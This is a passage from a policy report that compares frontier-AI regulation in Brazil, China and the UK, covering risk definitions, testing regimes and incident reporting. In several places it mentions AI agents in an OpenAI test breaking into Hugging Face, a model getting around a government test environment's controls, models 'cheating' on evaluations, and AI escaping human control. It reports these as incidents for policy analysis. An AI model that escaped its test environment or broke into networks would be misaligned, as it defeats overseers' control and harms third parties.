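For most AI systems, the preliminary assessment is voluntary, but a company that classifies its system's risk before release can get lighter penalties and priority in later procedures. Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to assess the expected level of risk, including potential systemic risk. Developers carry out this assessment themselves, so they normally make the first decision about whether the stricter duties apply.

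If it finds systemic risk, it must meet the requirements of Article 30 before it offers the system commercially:

- describe the model, and write technical documentation and instructions that others can understand;
- document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as far as is appropriate and technically feasible;
- document the risks that remain and that it cannot reduce;
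- use only data that it collected and processed lawfully, and publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources.

Only the second and third items deal directly with dangerous capabilities, and both require only documentation. Nothing on the list requires the developer to let outsiders test the model, protect its weights from theft or hold back a model whose remaining risks are too great. A developer could document that its model can help with cyberattacks and that it has found no way to prevent this, then release the model and still comply.

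The requirements apply to openly released models and to models built into other products. A developer that offers its model through a programming interface must keep cooperating with the companies that build on it for as long as it provides the service. However, the authorities can simplify or waive any of the duties on general-purpose systems, depending on the risk and the state of the technology.

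The bill's most thorough instrument, the algorithmic impact assessment, applies to high-risk uses. Before release, the developer or the company using the system must examine its risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures against those risks, and how well they work. It must update the assessment throughout the system's life and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. The developer must also share the assessment with the regulator for its sector.

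The bill requires an impact assessment if a hospital uses a frontier model to help with diagnoses and this poses a significant risk to patients. When the same model is sold as a general assistant, Article 30 may apply, but an impact assessment is required only if the authority orders one, because systemic risk alone is not enough. The model that could cause the widest harm may therefore get less scrutiny than a small system that sorts job applications.

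#### Incidents and internal testing

Companies would have to report serious security incidents to the regulator for their sector. The bill's examples include danger to life, interruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights or the democratic process. The water attack fits these examples well. After a report, the regulator could order the company to reverse or limit the incident's effects.

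But the duty begins only once the regulator has set a deadline and criteria for severity. Korea's draft notice, by contrast, already sets a 24-hour deadline for the first report. Another provision of the Brazilian bill requires companies to report an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights immediately after discovering it, even if nobody has been harmed. However, this provision appears among the rules on impact assessments, so a developer could argue that it applies only to high-risk systems.

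The bill leaves a larger gap for internal deployment. It exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real conditions. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have argued that the test behind the Hugging Face attack was exempt at least until its agents got onto the internet. By then, a duty to assess the risk in advance would have been of little use.

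#### Penalties

The maximum fine is 50 million reais per violation, roughly $9 million to $10 million. For a private company, the bill also limits the fine to 2% of its group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year. Under the more likely reading, both limits apply, so a group with Brazilian revenue of 100 million reais would face a fine of at most 2 million reais. The 50-million cap would be the lower limit only for groups with Brazilian revenue above 2.5 billion reais.

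Even so, the maximum fine is more than 400 times Korea's. It is still small for a leading AI developer because the calculation excludes everything the company earns outside Brazil.

The authorities could also suspend a system's development, supply or operation, partly or completely, temporarily or permanently. They could take preventive measures before a case ends if they had good reason to fear damage that would be hard to repair. As in Korea, a large foreign developer would probably take the power to suspend more seriously than the fine.

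### The ANPD and the sector regulators

The bill would connect existing regulators in a National System for Regulation and Governance of AI (SIA, its Portuguese initials) rather than create a new AI regulator. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), which has already used data protection law against Meta's AI training, would coordinate the system.

The ANPD would coordinate the sector regulators, but each would keep its own powers to make rules, supervise and punish, and the bill states that none is subordinate to another. If a company used a frontier model to run part of an electricity network, the energy regulator would write the specific rules and check compliance. The ANPD would issue general rules with the other members, including on impact assessments and incident reports, and would represent Brazil in international AI bodies.

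The ANPD would also regulate any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. This is probably its most important role for frontier models. A company that only sells access to a general-purpose model is not a bank, a hospital or an electricity supplier, so the ANPD would most likely supervise it directly. The ANPD would also approve codes of conduct for general-purpose systems, which developers could use to show that they comply.

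The arrangement suits harms within one sector, because the energy regulator, for example, knows more about power stations than a new AI agency would. It is less suited to frontier models, because the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, and judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a network takes different specialists. The ANPD's explicit power to audit covers high-risk systems and systems with significant legal effects, but the provision does not mention systemic risk. The ANPD could probably use its general supervisory powers to audit for systemic risk, but a developer might contest that.

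### How the Senate softened the text

Pacheco's original bill was stricter in one respect, since it would have required a preliminary assessment of every AI system before release (AGORA, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, 2023). But it only listed the prevention of systemic risks as a principle and did not define them. The definition and the duties attached to it came later.

Much of the softening took place within two weeks. On November 28, 2024, Gomes presented a version that dropped protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs and workers' participation in impact reports. Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation, writes that he did so at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. The organisation publicly objected to weakening the bill and describes the new text as a move away from strict duties on high-risk activities and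 towards private interests.

Gomes's report of December 3 confirms part of this account. He writes that the rules on assessments had become considerably more flexible out of respect for economic freedom, and that the preliminary assessment had changed from an obligation into good practice. He also removed internet platforms' systems from the high-risk list, arguing that the category was too vague and that the law must not threaten freedom of expression. In Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial*, he gives a more political reason, an agreement between the parties to get the bill to a vote.

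The December 3 report kept a criterion that the opposition disliked, which let regulators classify a new use as high-risk if it endangered the integrity of information, freedom of expression or the democratic process. The Senate's final text omits it. Brasil de Fato reports that Gomes removed two provisions on information integrity at the opposition's request. It quotes a critic who called this a further dilution but thought it might have little effect, because information integrity remained among the bill's general foundations. That seems too optimistic, since a general foundation gives a regulator much weaker grounds for action than an explicit criterion.

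The bill did lose a good deal, as critics say, but most of what it lost concerned workers, platforms and ordinary high-risk systems. It kept its duties on systemic risk. Gomes rejected four amendments that would have limited the duties on general-purpose and generative systems to those classed as high-risk, which would have removed the only part of the bill that applies to a model regardless of its use. He also rejected an amendment that would have removed violations of fundamental rights and harm to the democratic process from the list of incidents that companies must report.

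The Senate then approved the bill without a roll-call vote, and its record names only four senators who opposed it.

### The Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber set up a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Ribeiro had planned to deliver his text by the end of 2025 but missed that date. On May 28, 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he expected the report on June 9 and a vote that year, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*. He acknowledged that some people wanted to wait until 2027, but argued that parliament could not delay any longer.

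Ribeiro's main proposal is to take the classification of risk levels out of the bill and leave it to regulators. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*, he explains that a technology may be high-risk when new and stop being so once people have tested it and controlled its risks. A list in a statute would then be out of date, and only parliament could correct it.

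His concern is reasonable, but the Senate's text already addresses much of it. The text lets regulators add high-risk uses, requires them to keep reviewing the classification, and allows a company to petition to have its system excluded. Gomes had defended an open list for the same reason, that regulation should be able to adapt, while insisting that regulators explain their decisions. Ribeiro's plan would mainly remove the minimum set by law. A system that decides whom to hire is generally high-risk from the start under the Senate's text, but under his plan it might be subject to no special requirements until a regulator acted.

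His example also leaves out cases where a model's risk rises after release because users discover new abilities or connect it to tools. A regulator with few staff may be slow to notice these changes.

Reports of his plan mention autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and recruitment, all high-risk uses, but do not explain what would happen to the separate definition of systemic risk. If he removed that definition too, regulators would have to decide whether frontier models need special rules at all. If he kept it, the change would matter less for these models, because the Senate's definition already leaves most of the judgement to developers and regulators.

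The report expected on June 9 did not appear. Motta postponed the vote because the Chamber was still drafting its text and wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). An agreement in advance makes sense, because the Senate must approve any changes the Chamber makes. Two weeks later, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026), but that bill is no substitute for duties on frontier models.

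On August 25, in the middle of an election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the rapporteur of Bill 2338. To become law by the end of 2026, the bill would have needed approval from the committee, the full Chamber, the Senate and then the president in the remaining four months. That was possible but unlikely, and there is no confirmed sign that it happened. The bill's definition of systemic risk has no legal force until the bill is enacted.

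### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, while Brazil's is still a bill. Drafts of Vietnam's law reportedly contained provisions on general-purpose models with systemic risk, but it is unconfirmed whether the final law kept them. The drafts are poor evidence that it did, since a bill can change late, as Brazil's did substantially in the last two weeks before the Senate's vote. If the final law kept the provisions, Vietnam would have binding rules where Brazil has only proposed them. Their effect would still depend on whether they rely on compute, capability or a broad description of harm, and on what they require before a model's release.

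## China: binding rules on public services, guidance on catastrophic risk

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Several leading developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are based there, so Chinese officials can question engineers whom a Brazilian regulator could not reach. But the binding rules mostly concern the text and images produced by services offered to the public. The state deals with weapons, loss of control and other catastrophic risks mainly through guidance.

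No general AI law connects the two. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), published on November 4, notes that China still has no unified national statute on AI. Developers have to work with separate instruments of very different legal weight:

| Instrument | Status | What it applies to | Treatment of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Tests of content, with little on capability |
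| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding law, but it gives tasks to the state | AI in general | Calls for risk monitoring and safety supervision |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Advisory | AI from research to everyday use | Covers weapons knowledge and loss of control |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Guidance | AI agents | Ask developers to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour |
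| Export registration (2026) | Binding in the interim, with full controls still in draft | Transfers of listed technology abroad | Uses model size and rank as triggers, but requires no safety test |

### The generative AI measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the measures with six other central regulators on July 10, 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Their full title still includes the word "interim", as shown in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

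The binding rules cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model or how capable it is. A weak chatbot and a frontier model fall under the same rules if both are open to the public there. The rules don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

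A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most general-purpose chatbots could. This criterion indicates that the regulators were thinking more about political and social influence than about weapons or cyberattacks.

The Chinese term translated here as "security", *anquan*, can also mean "safety", as a translator's note explains in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, an English version of a 2024 draft standard. A Chinese "security assessment" may therefore have little to do with hacking, and a standard on "AI safety" may not mention loss of control.

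### One model from assessment to filing

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained a frontier model and wants to launch a public chatbot. For the assessment it would turn to a national standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would find it hard to satisfy the regulator. Its authors based it on a technical document of February 2024 from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The earlier document sets these main tests:

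1. **Training data.** Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. **Answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, which stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

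The company then sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, which can test the model itself before the national regulator decides. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime, which is more accurate than "filing" because the state can stop a public launch. In South Korea, by contrast, developers can start selling and submit their documents later.

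Nearly all of the 31 risks concern content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination, infringement of copyright and trade secrets, and violations of privacy. A smaller group concerns answers that are too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information or critical infrastructure. Of the 31, these risks are the closest to the failure of a shared service.

None of the three tests measures a dangerous capability, so a model with a strong ability to attack networks could pass them all. A tester might ask the chatbot how to attack a waterworks and record a pass when it refuses. Refusing helps protect against a casual user, but it does not show whether the model could find a flaw in the waterworks' software if someone presented the task as routine maintenance. The tests also do not give the model tools and many hours to see whether it stays within its limits, which is how the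 problem at OpenAI came to light.

This emphasis fits the history of Chinese regulation. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), finds that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. Concerns about privacy, discrimination and effects on workers have mattered less.

If a provider breaks the measures, regulators can order it to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can punish it under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

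### The AI article of the Cybersecurity Law

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026, added an article on AI. The article calls for stronger risk monitoring and assessment and for safety supervision. It also commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure.

The article directs the state and imposes no duties on developers. It contains no test, no reporting deadline and no class of models that need special care, so a prosecutor could hardly accuse a company of violating it. Its main value is as a legal basis for later rules, such as a requirement to test models for cyberattack capabilities.

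The amendment's higher fines for ordinary cybersecurity failures have a more immediate effect. The maximum is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious cases, such as a failure that disables critical infrastructure. That is about 70 times South Korea's maximum under the AI Basic Act. But the fine punishes a network operator for poor security and would not require a developer to find out beforehand what its model can do.

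### What Framework 2.0 covers

The CAC guided the writing of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which deals directly with catastrophic risk but is not binding. TC260 released version 1.0 on September 9, 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that Alibaba, Huawei, research laboratories and universities contributed.

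Both versions sort risks into three classes, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes:

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as bias in training data, answers that nobody can explain and weakness against manipulated inputs.
- Application risks come from how people use it. They include deepfakes, failures of critical infrastructure and access to knowledge about nuclear or biochemical weapons.
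- Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, heavy electricity use and, at the extreme, AI that escapes human control.

The classes cover most of what other countries call systemic risk, but they do not work like a legal definition. The framework sets no minimum level of damage, and a developer does not take on different duties if its model presents a derivative risk. The framework also puts students' overreliance on chatbots in the same class as the loss of human control.

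Version 2.0 warns of a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and of terrorists obtaining that knowledge through AI. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgment that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. Version 2.0 proposes keeping sensitive data in these fields out of training.

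Filtering the training data would help, but the drafters are particularly concerned about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. A model that never saw a paper on nerve agents during training could still find one this way and explain it. Filtering also would not stop a model from working out a missing step from ordinary chemistry.

Version 1.0 already contained a loss-of-control scenario in which a future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0 adds that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory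 calls the shift from merely preventing risks to keeping AI under human control a "major leap".

The countermeasures are more ordinary. Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should build circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These precautions are sensible, but a stop button works only if someone knows when to press it, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alert.

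### What changed from version 1.0

Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. The first version gave general advice to different groups, such as developers and users. The second gives more than 30 measures, arranged by the stage of a system's life:

- During research and development, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of the model if a new one misbehaves.
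- Before deployment, they should check outside tools for security flaws.
- In operation, providers should keep logs and mark AI-generated content.
- Providers should also advise users not to enter sensitive data or rely on the system too heavily.

The framework gives engineers specific tasks, but its parts on extreme risk fall short of an "instruction manual". Checking that a model has no dangerous knowledge is much harder than checking whether logs exist, and the framework sets no pass mark for it.

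Version 2.0 also grades risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. This could work better than a compute threshold, because a small but capable model used in a power station could receive a high grade. Models used only inside the company that built them are harder to grade. OpenAI's research model, which only the company used, would have scored high on intelligence and very low on scale, so its grade would have depended on how the regulator weighed the factors.

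### From guidance to tests

Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classifying and grading risk. Such a standard could set out which systems need close examination, but someone would still have to examine them.

By July 2026, Chinese authorities had also begun to build a safety benchmark for large models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These matter to users, but they are very different from a model helping with a weapon or escaping a test environment. There is no confirmed sign that either project has produced a required test for those capabilities.

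The CAC and other authorities went further on agents in May 2026, when they issued guidelines asking developers to improve at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside tampering with data and algorithms, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These steps apply to what OpenAI's agents did much more directly than a test of 2,000 chatbot questions does. But the guidelines carry no reported penalty, and a request to improve is hard to enforce.

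Developers may also commission outside safety assessments under Chinese standards, but this is voluntary, so the companies that most need an assessment can skip it.

### Models that never become a public service

The 2023 measures apply only once a company offers a service to the public, so they do not cover internal deployment. A Chinese developer could run hundreds of agents on an unreleased model, as OpenAI did, without completing an assessment or a filing. If the agents broke into someone's network, the Cybersecurity Law and criminal law would apply only after the damage was done.

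Framework 2.0 offers guidance on research and development, the stage that the binding rules omit. The state also has informal influence over a laboratory in Hangzhou, even without a legal duty. Officials can ask to see a model, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse. Outsiders cannot know how often officials ask, or whether the people they send could recognise a dangerous capability.

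### Open weights

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. If a company also runs a public chatbot on such a model in China, it must file the chatbot with the CAC. Publishing the weights is probably not a "service" under the measures, and people who download them in other countries have no reason to deal with the CAC. Action against a company's own app, such as the steps foreign privacy regulators have taken against DeepSeek, does not affect these downloaded copies either.

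Refusal tests lose most of their value once a model's weights are public, because anyone can then fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 China's first authoritative discussion of the risks from open weights. It describes how a flaw in a base model can spread into everything that others build on it, and how criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Its only proposed countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying, is to assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly, and this does not address deliberate misuse.

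Openness also has safety benefits. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. Both attackers and defenders can inspect such a model and run it on their own machines. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, got around the controls of a British government test environment in August 2026.

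#### Export controls

China's first binding rule triggered by a model's size may come from trade law. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. The draft would restrict the export of core technology, including weights and source code, for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

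The ministry opened the draft to comment for a month, but the registration requirement took effect at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology to foreign ownership, license it abroad or come under foreign control.

A parameter threshold is cruder than a compute threshold. By the usual formula, training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, the figure would be 2.4 × 10^25, below South Korea's threshold, but the Chinese draft would treat both models alike. The top-ten criterion at least adjusts as the technology advances, although a company may not know its rank until competitors release their models.

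A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would keep AI "under human control" and prevent non-state groups from attacking infrastructure. ChinaTalk points out that Beijing has recently used the same list to turn China's industrial strengths, such as rare earths, into bargaining power. The draft fits that purpose better than the ministry's safety explanation. It requires no test of what a model can do. It would also exempt open-source technology already in the public domain, and other open-source exports could receive automatic licences, even though open-source models are the easiest for non-state groups to obtain.

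The wording leaves some doubt about new releases, since a model is not in the public domain until its developer publishes it. The first publication might therefore need a licence, even if that licence is automatic. If the ministry withheld the licence, China would have a way to control open weights that the 2023 measures do not provide.

### Preparation for a law, or a substitute for one

This guidance can plausibly be read in two ways. The first is that China writes guidance and standards to learn what works, then makes it binding. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese authorities to do this much faster than American ones would. TC260 published a draft plan for safety standards four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within the next nine months. The tests for chatbots similarly went from a technical document to a national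 standard.

On the second reading, guidance lets the state appear active while it delays rules that might slow its companies down. Geopolitechs writes that the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and that it keeps its influence through TC260 and updates to the framework. Sheehan and Singer partly agree. They think Beijing hopes standards and evaluations will make burdensome regulation unnecessary, and that it still gives development more weight than risk.

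China's guidance on content became binding quickly, because the authorities already wanted to control content and companies could test for it. Its guidance on weapons knowledge and loss of control has circulated since 2024 but has not produced a binding test. Good tests for these capabilities are hard to write in any country, so one may still come. But in late 2026 a developer could meet its filing duties without doing most of what Framework 2.0 recommends on extreme risk.

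Official promises of a general AI law have become more frequent. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no bill followed. At the annual parliamentary session in 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, and a foreign ministry official repeated the point at the United Nations in August. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said that China would speed up a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. Wang also promised rules on data, computing and algorithms, with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

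Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that Wang also said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws. The government would ease the burden with transition periods and sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under relaxed rules. It would also keep encouraging open AI under the five-year plan to 2030.

If they became law, standards for the whole life cycle could cover internal deployment, and a duty to disclose incidents would give regulators information that the filing system does not. Wang gave no text or date for these rules, so his statement is better evidence of the direction of regulation than of its pace. The commitment to open AI makes strict limits on publishing weights unlikely before 2030.

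### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States agreed on an AI dialogue at a summit in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are otherwise almost the same. The two governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents.

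Each country could receive warnings through the channel about models that its own law does not cover. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On November 10 he added that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

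Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about which incidents would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met Chan's test, though it would probably have met one like Triolo's if any of the systems had been in China. A low threshold would produce more warnings than officials could use, but a high one would miss early signs of worse incidents.

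Triolo also points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. China already makes network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents, but that requirement may not cover an agent that misbehaves inside a laboratory without damaging a network.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for both countries to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. It is unconfirmed whether officials held the November round of the dialogue or put the incident channel into operation. Washington had restricted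 remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the summit, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures.

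## United Kingdom: voluntary testing and a promised law

The United Kingdom has no law that defines systemic risk from AI or creates safety duties specifically for developers of especially capable models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the science and technology department, tests many frontier models before their developers release them. AISI's staff may therefore know more about an unreleased American model than South Korea's ministry does, but unlike the ministry, AISI can only ask a developer to correct a problem, not order it to.

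### What AISI can see

A Conservative government launched the institute in 2023. Its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press (2026).

Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to give AISI early access to their models, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. AISI's researchers assess what a model can do, and the developer decides whether to change it and when to release it.

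Narayan's claim leaves out Chinese developers. AISI can test a model with published weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, without the developer's permission, but only after release.

Much of AISI's published work concerns cyberattacks. One of its measurements tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete without human help. Researchers generally measure this by collecting tasks of varying difficulty, estimating how long a skilled person would need for each, and finding the length at which a model still succeeds at a chosen rate. They then compare models released at different times. AISI first found that this length was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time was under five months, and AISI says the strongest models since then have improved faster still.

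If models could complete one-hour tasks at the start of a year, they would manage tasks of almost three hours by the end of it at the old rate, and more than five hours at the new rate. But these figures describe a trend across many models, so a minister cannot use them to judge whether a particular model is safe to release. Practice targets may also be easier to attack than a network with people defending it.

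AISI also studies what it calls cheating, in which a model acts outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. Its research suggests that more capable models could cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. A model that finds a way around an exercise may also get a score that reflects neither its skill nor its obedience.

No statute sets out what AISI may publish. It releases general research, but what it can disclose about an unreleased model presumably depends on its agreement with the developer. Some secrecy would be sensible even under a law, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. But secrecy also means outsiders cannot tell whether AISI warned a company about a model that later caused harm.

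### What AISI cannot do

AISI has no statutory powers, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* pointed out in 2025. It cannot impose a fine, delay a release or compel a developer to hand over a model.

Because testing is voluntary, Anthropic could decide not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the decision raised fears that American companies would keep new models under US control. A voluntary system can continue after one refusal, but the government learns least about the models that companies would rather not show it.

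Early access also doesn't necessarily cover internal deployment, because a developer may give AISI a model shortly before public launch, after its own staff have used it for months. AISI could have examined the model behind the Hugging Face attack beforehand only if OpenAI had offered it.

### The promise of a law

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour pledged binding legislation for the handful of companies that build frontier models. The new government was more cautious in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. This is an opinion piece by the sponsor of a separate AI regulation bill, who has an interest in showing that ministers have delayed, but other accounts confirm the main events.

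There was talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024, but none appeared. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI systems would be catastrophic. Yet by September 2025, shortly before Liz Kendall replaced him, the government had not published a consultation. Another promised consultation had not appeared by spring 2026.

Ministers' answers in Parliament also became less specific. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd said that people must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January 2026, Narayan was asked for the timetable of an AI bill and replied that the government does not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

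The next session began in May 2026 without a frontier AI bill. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, but according to the commentary on Mondaq, there has been no progress towards one under him either, and the next King's Speech is expected in late 2027 at the earliest. The government could act sooner, because it can introduce a bill that no King's Speech has mentioned, but this timetable makes that less likely.

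Narayan came closest to reviving the promise in his August interview, when he said that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. His reported comments include no test for deciding when that has happened. A refusal to share a leading model could plausibly count, but there is no confirmed sign that the government saw Anthropic's decision that way.

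### The government's reasons and its critics' replies

The government argues that it is better to regulate AI by how it is used, because companies can keep innovating while existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom, deal with risks in their own fields. AISI's findings are supposed to inform these regulators.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that AI was developing faster than they could regulate it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been frozen for more than a decade. More money would help with biased hiring software, but it would not make any of these regulators responsible for finding out whether an unreleased model can attack a power station.

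In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive new AI law because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights. It also wanted a single regulator. This goes much further than Labour's promise, which concerned only a few companies. A comprehensive law could protect people from many harms unrelated to frontier models, but it would take longer to write and give more industries a reason to oppose it, so the narrow bill of 2024 would probably be a quicker way to address systemic risk alone.

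Ministers also point out that AI crosses borders. Lord Leong told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the risks require international leadership, and listed the government's work with the G7, the G20, the United Nations and other bodies (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government made a similar argument against a "kill switch", which some peers had proposed in amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendments would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in a catastrophe. According to a second commentary on Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere.

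That objection holds for a model running in California, but it is weak against a power over a data centre in Britain. If an AI system there were disrupting hospitals, switching it off would help even if copies existed abroad. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacks the powers it needs to intervene in an AI crisis. It called the safeguards that depend on companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile", as Whittaker reports.

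The government has also delayed the law because it wants Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment, and strict rules could put companies off. Critics reply that clear rules can attract business. They cite the relaxed testing environment that Britain created for financial technology, which nearly a hundred jurisdictions have copied. That example supports regulation in general better than it supports duties on frontier developers, because it helped small firms try out products rather than restricting a few powerful ones.

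Ministers can hardly cite public opinion as a reason to delay the law. In a YouGov poll cited by City AM, nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator, 90% wanted companies to need approval before training frontier models, and three-quarters wanted AISI to have statutory powers. However, few respondents will have weighed the drawbacks of such rules, and people tend to support safety measures when the question doesn't mention any.

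### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

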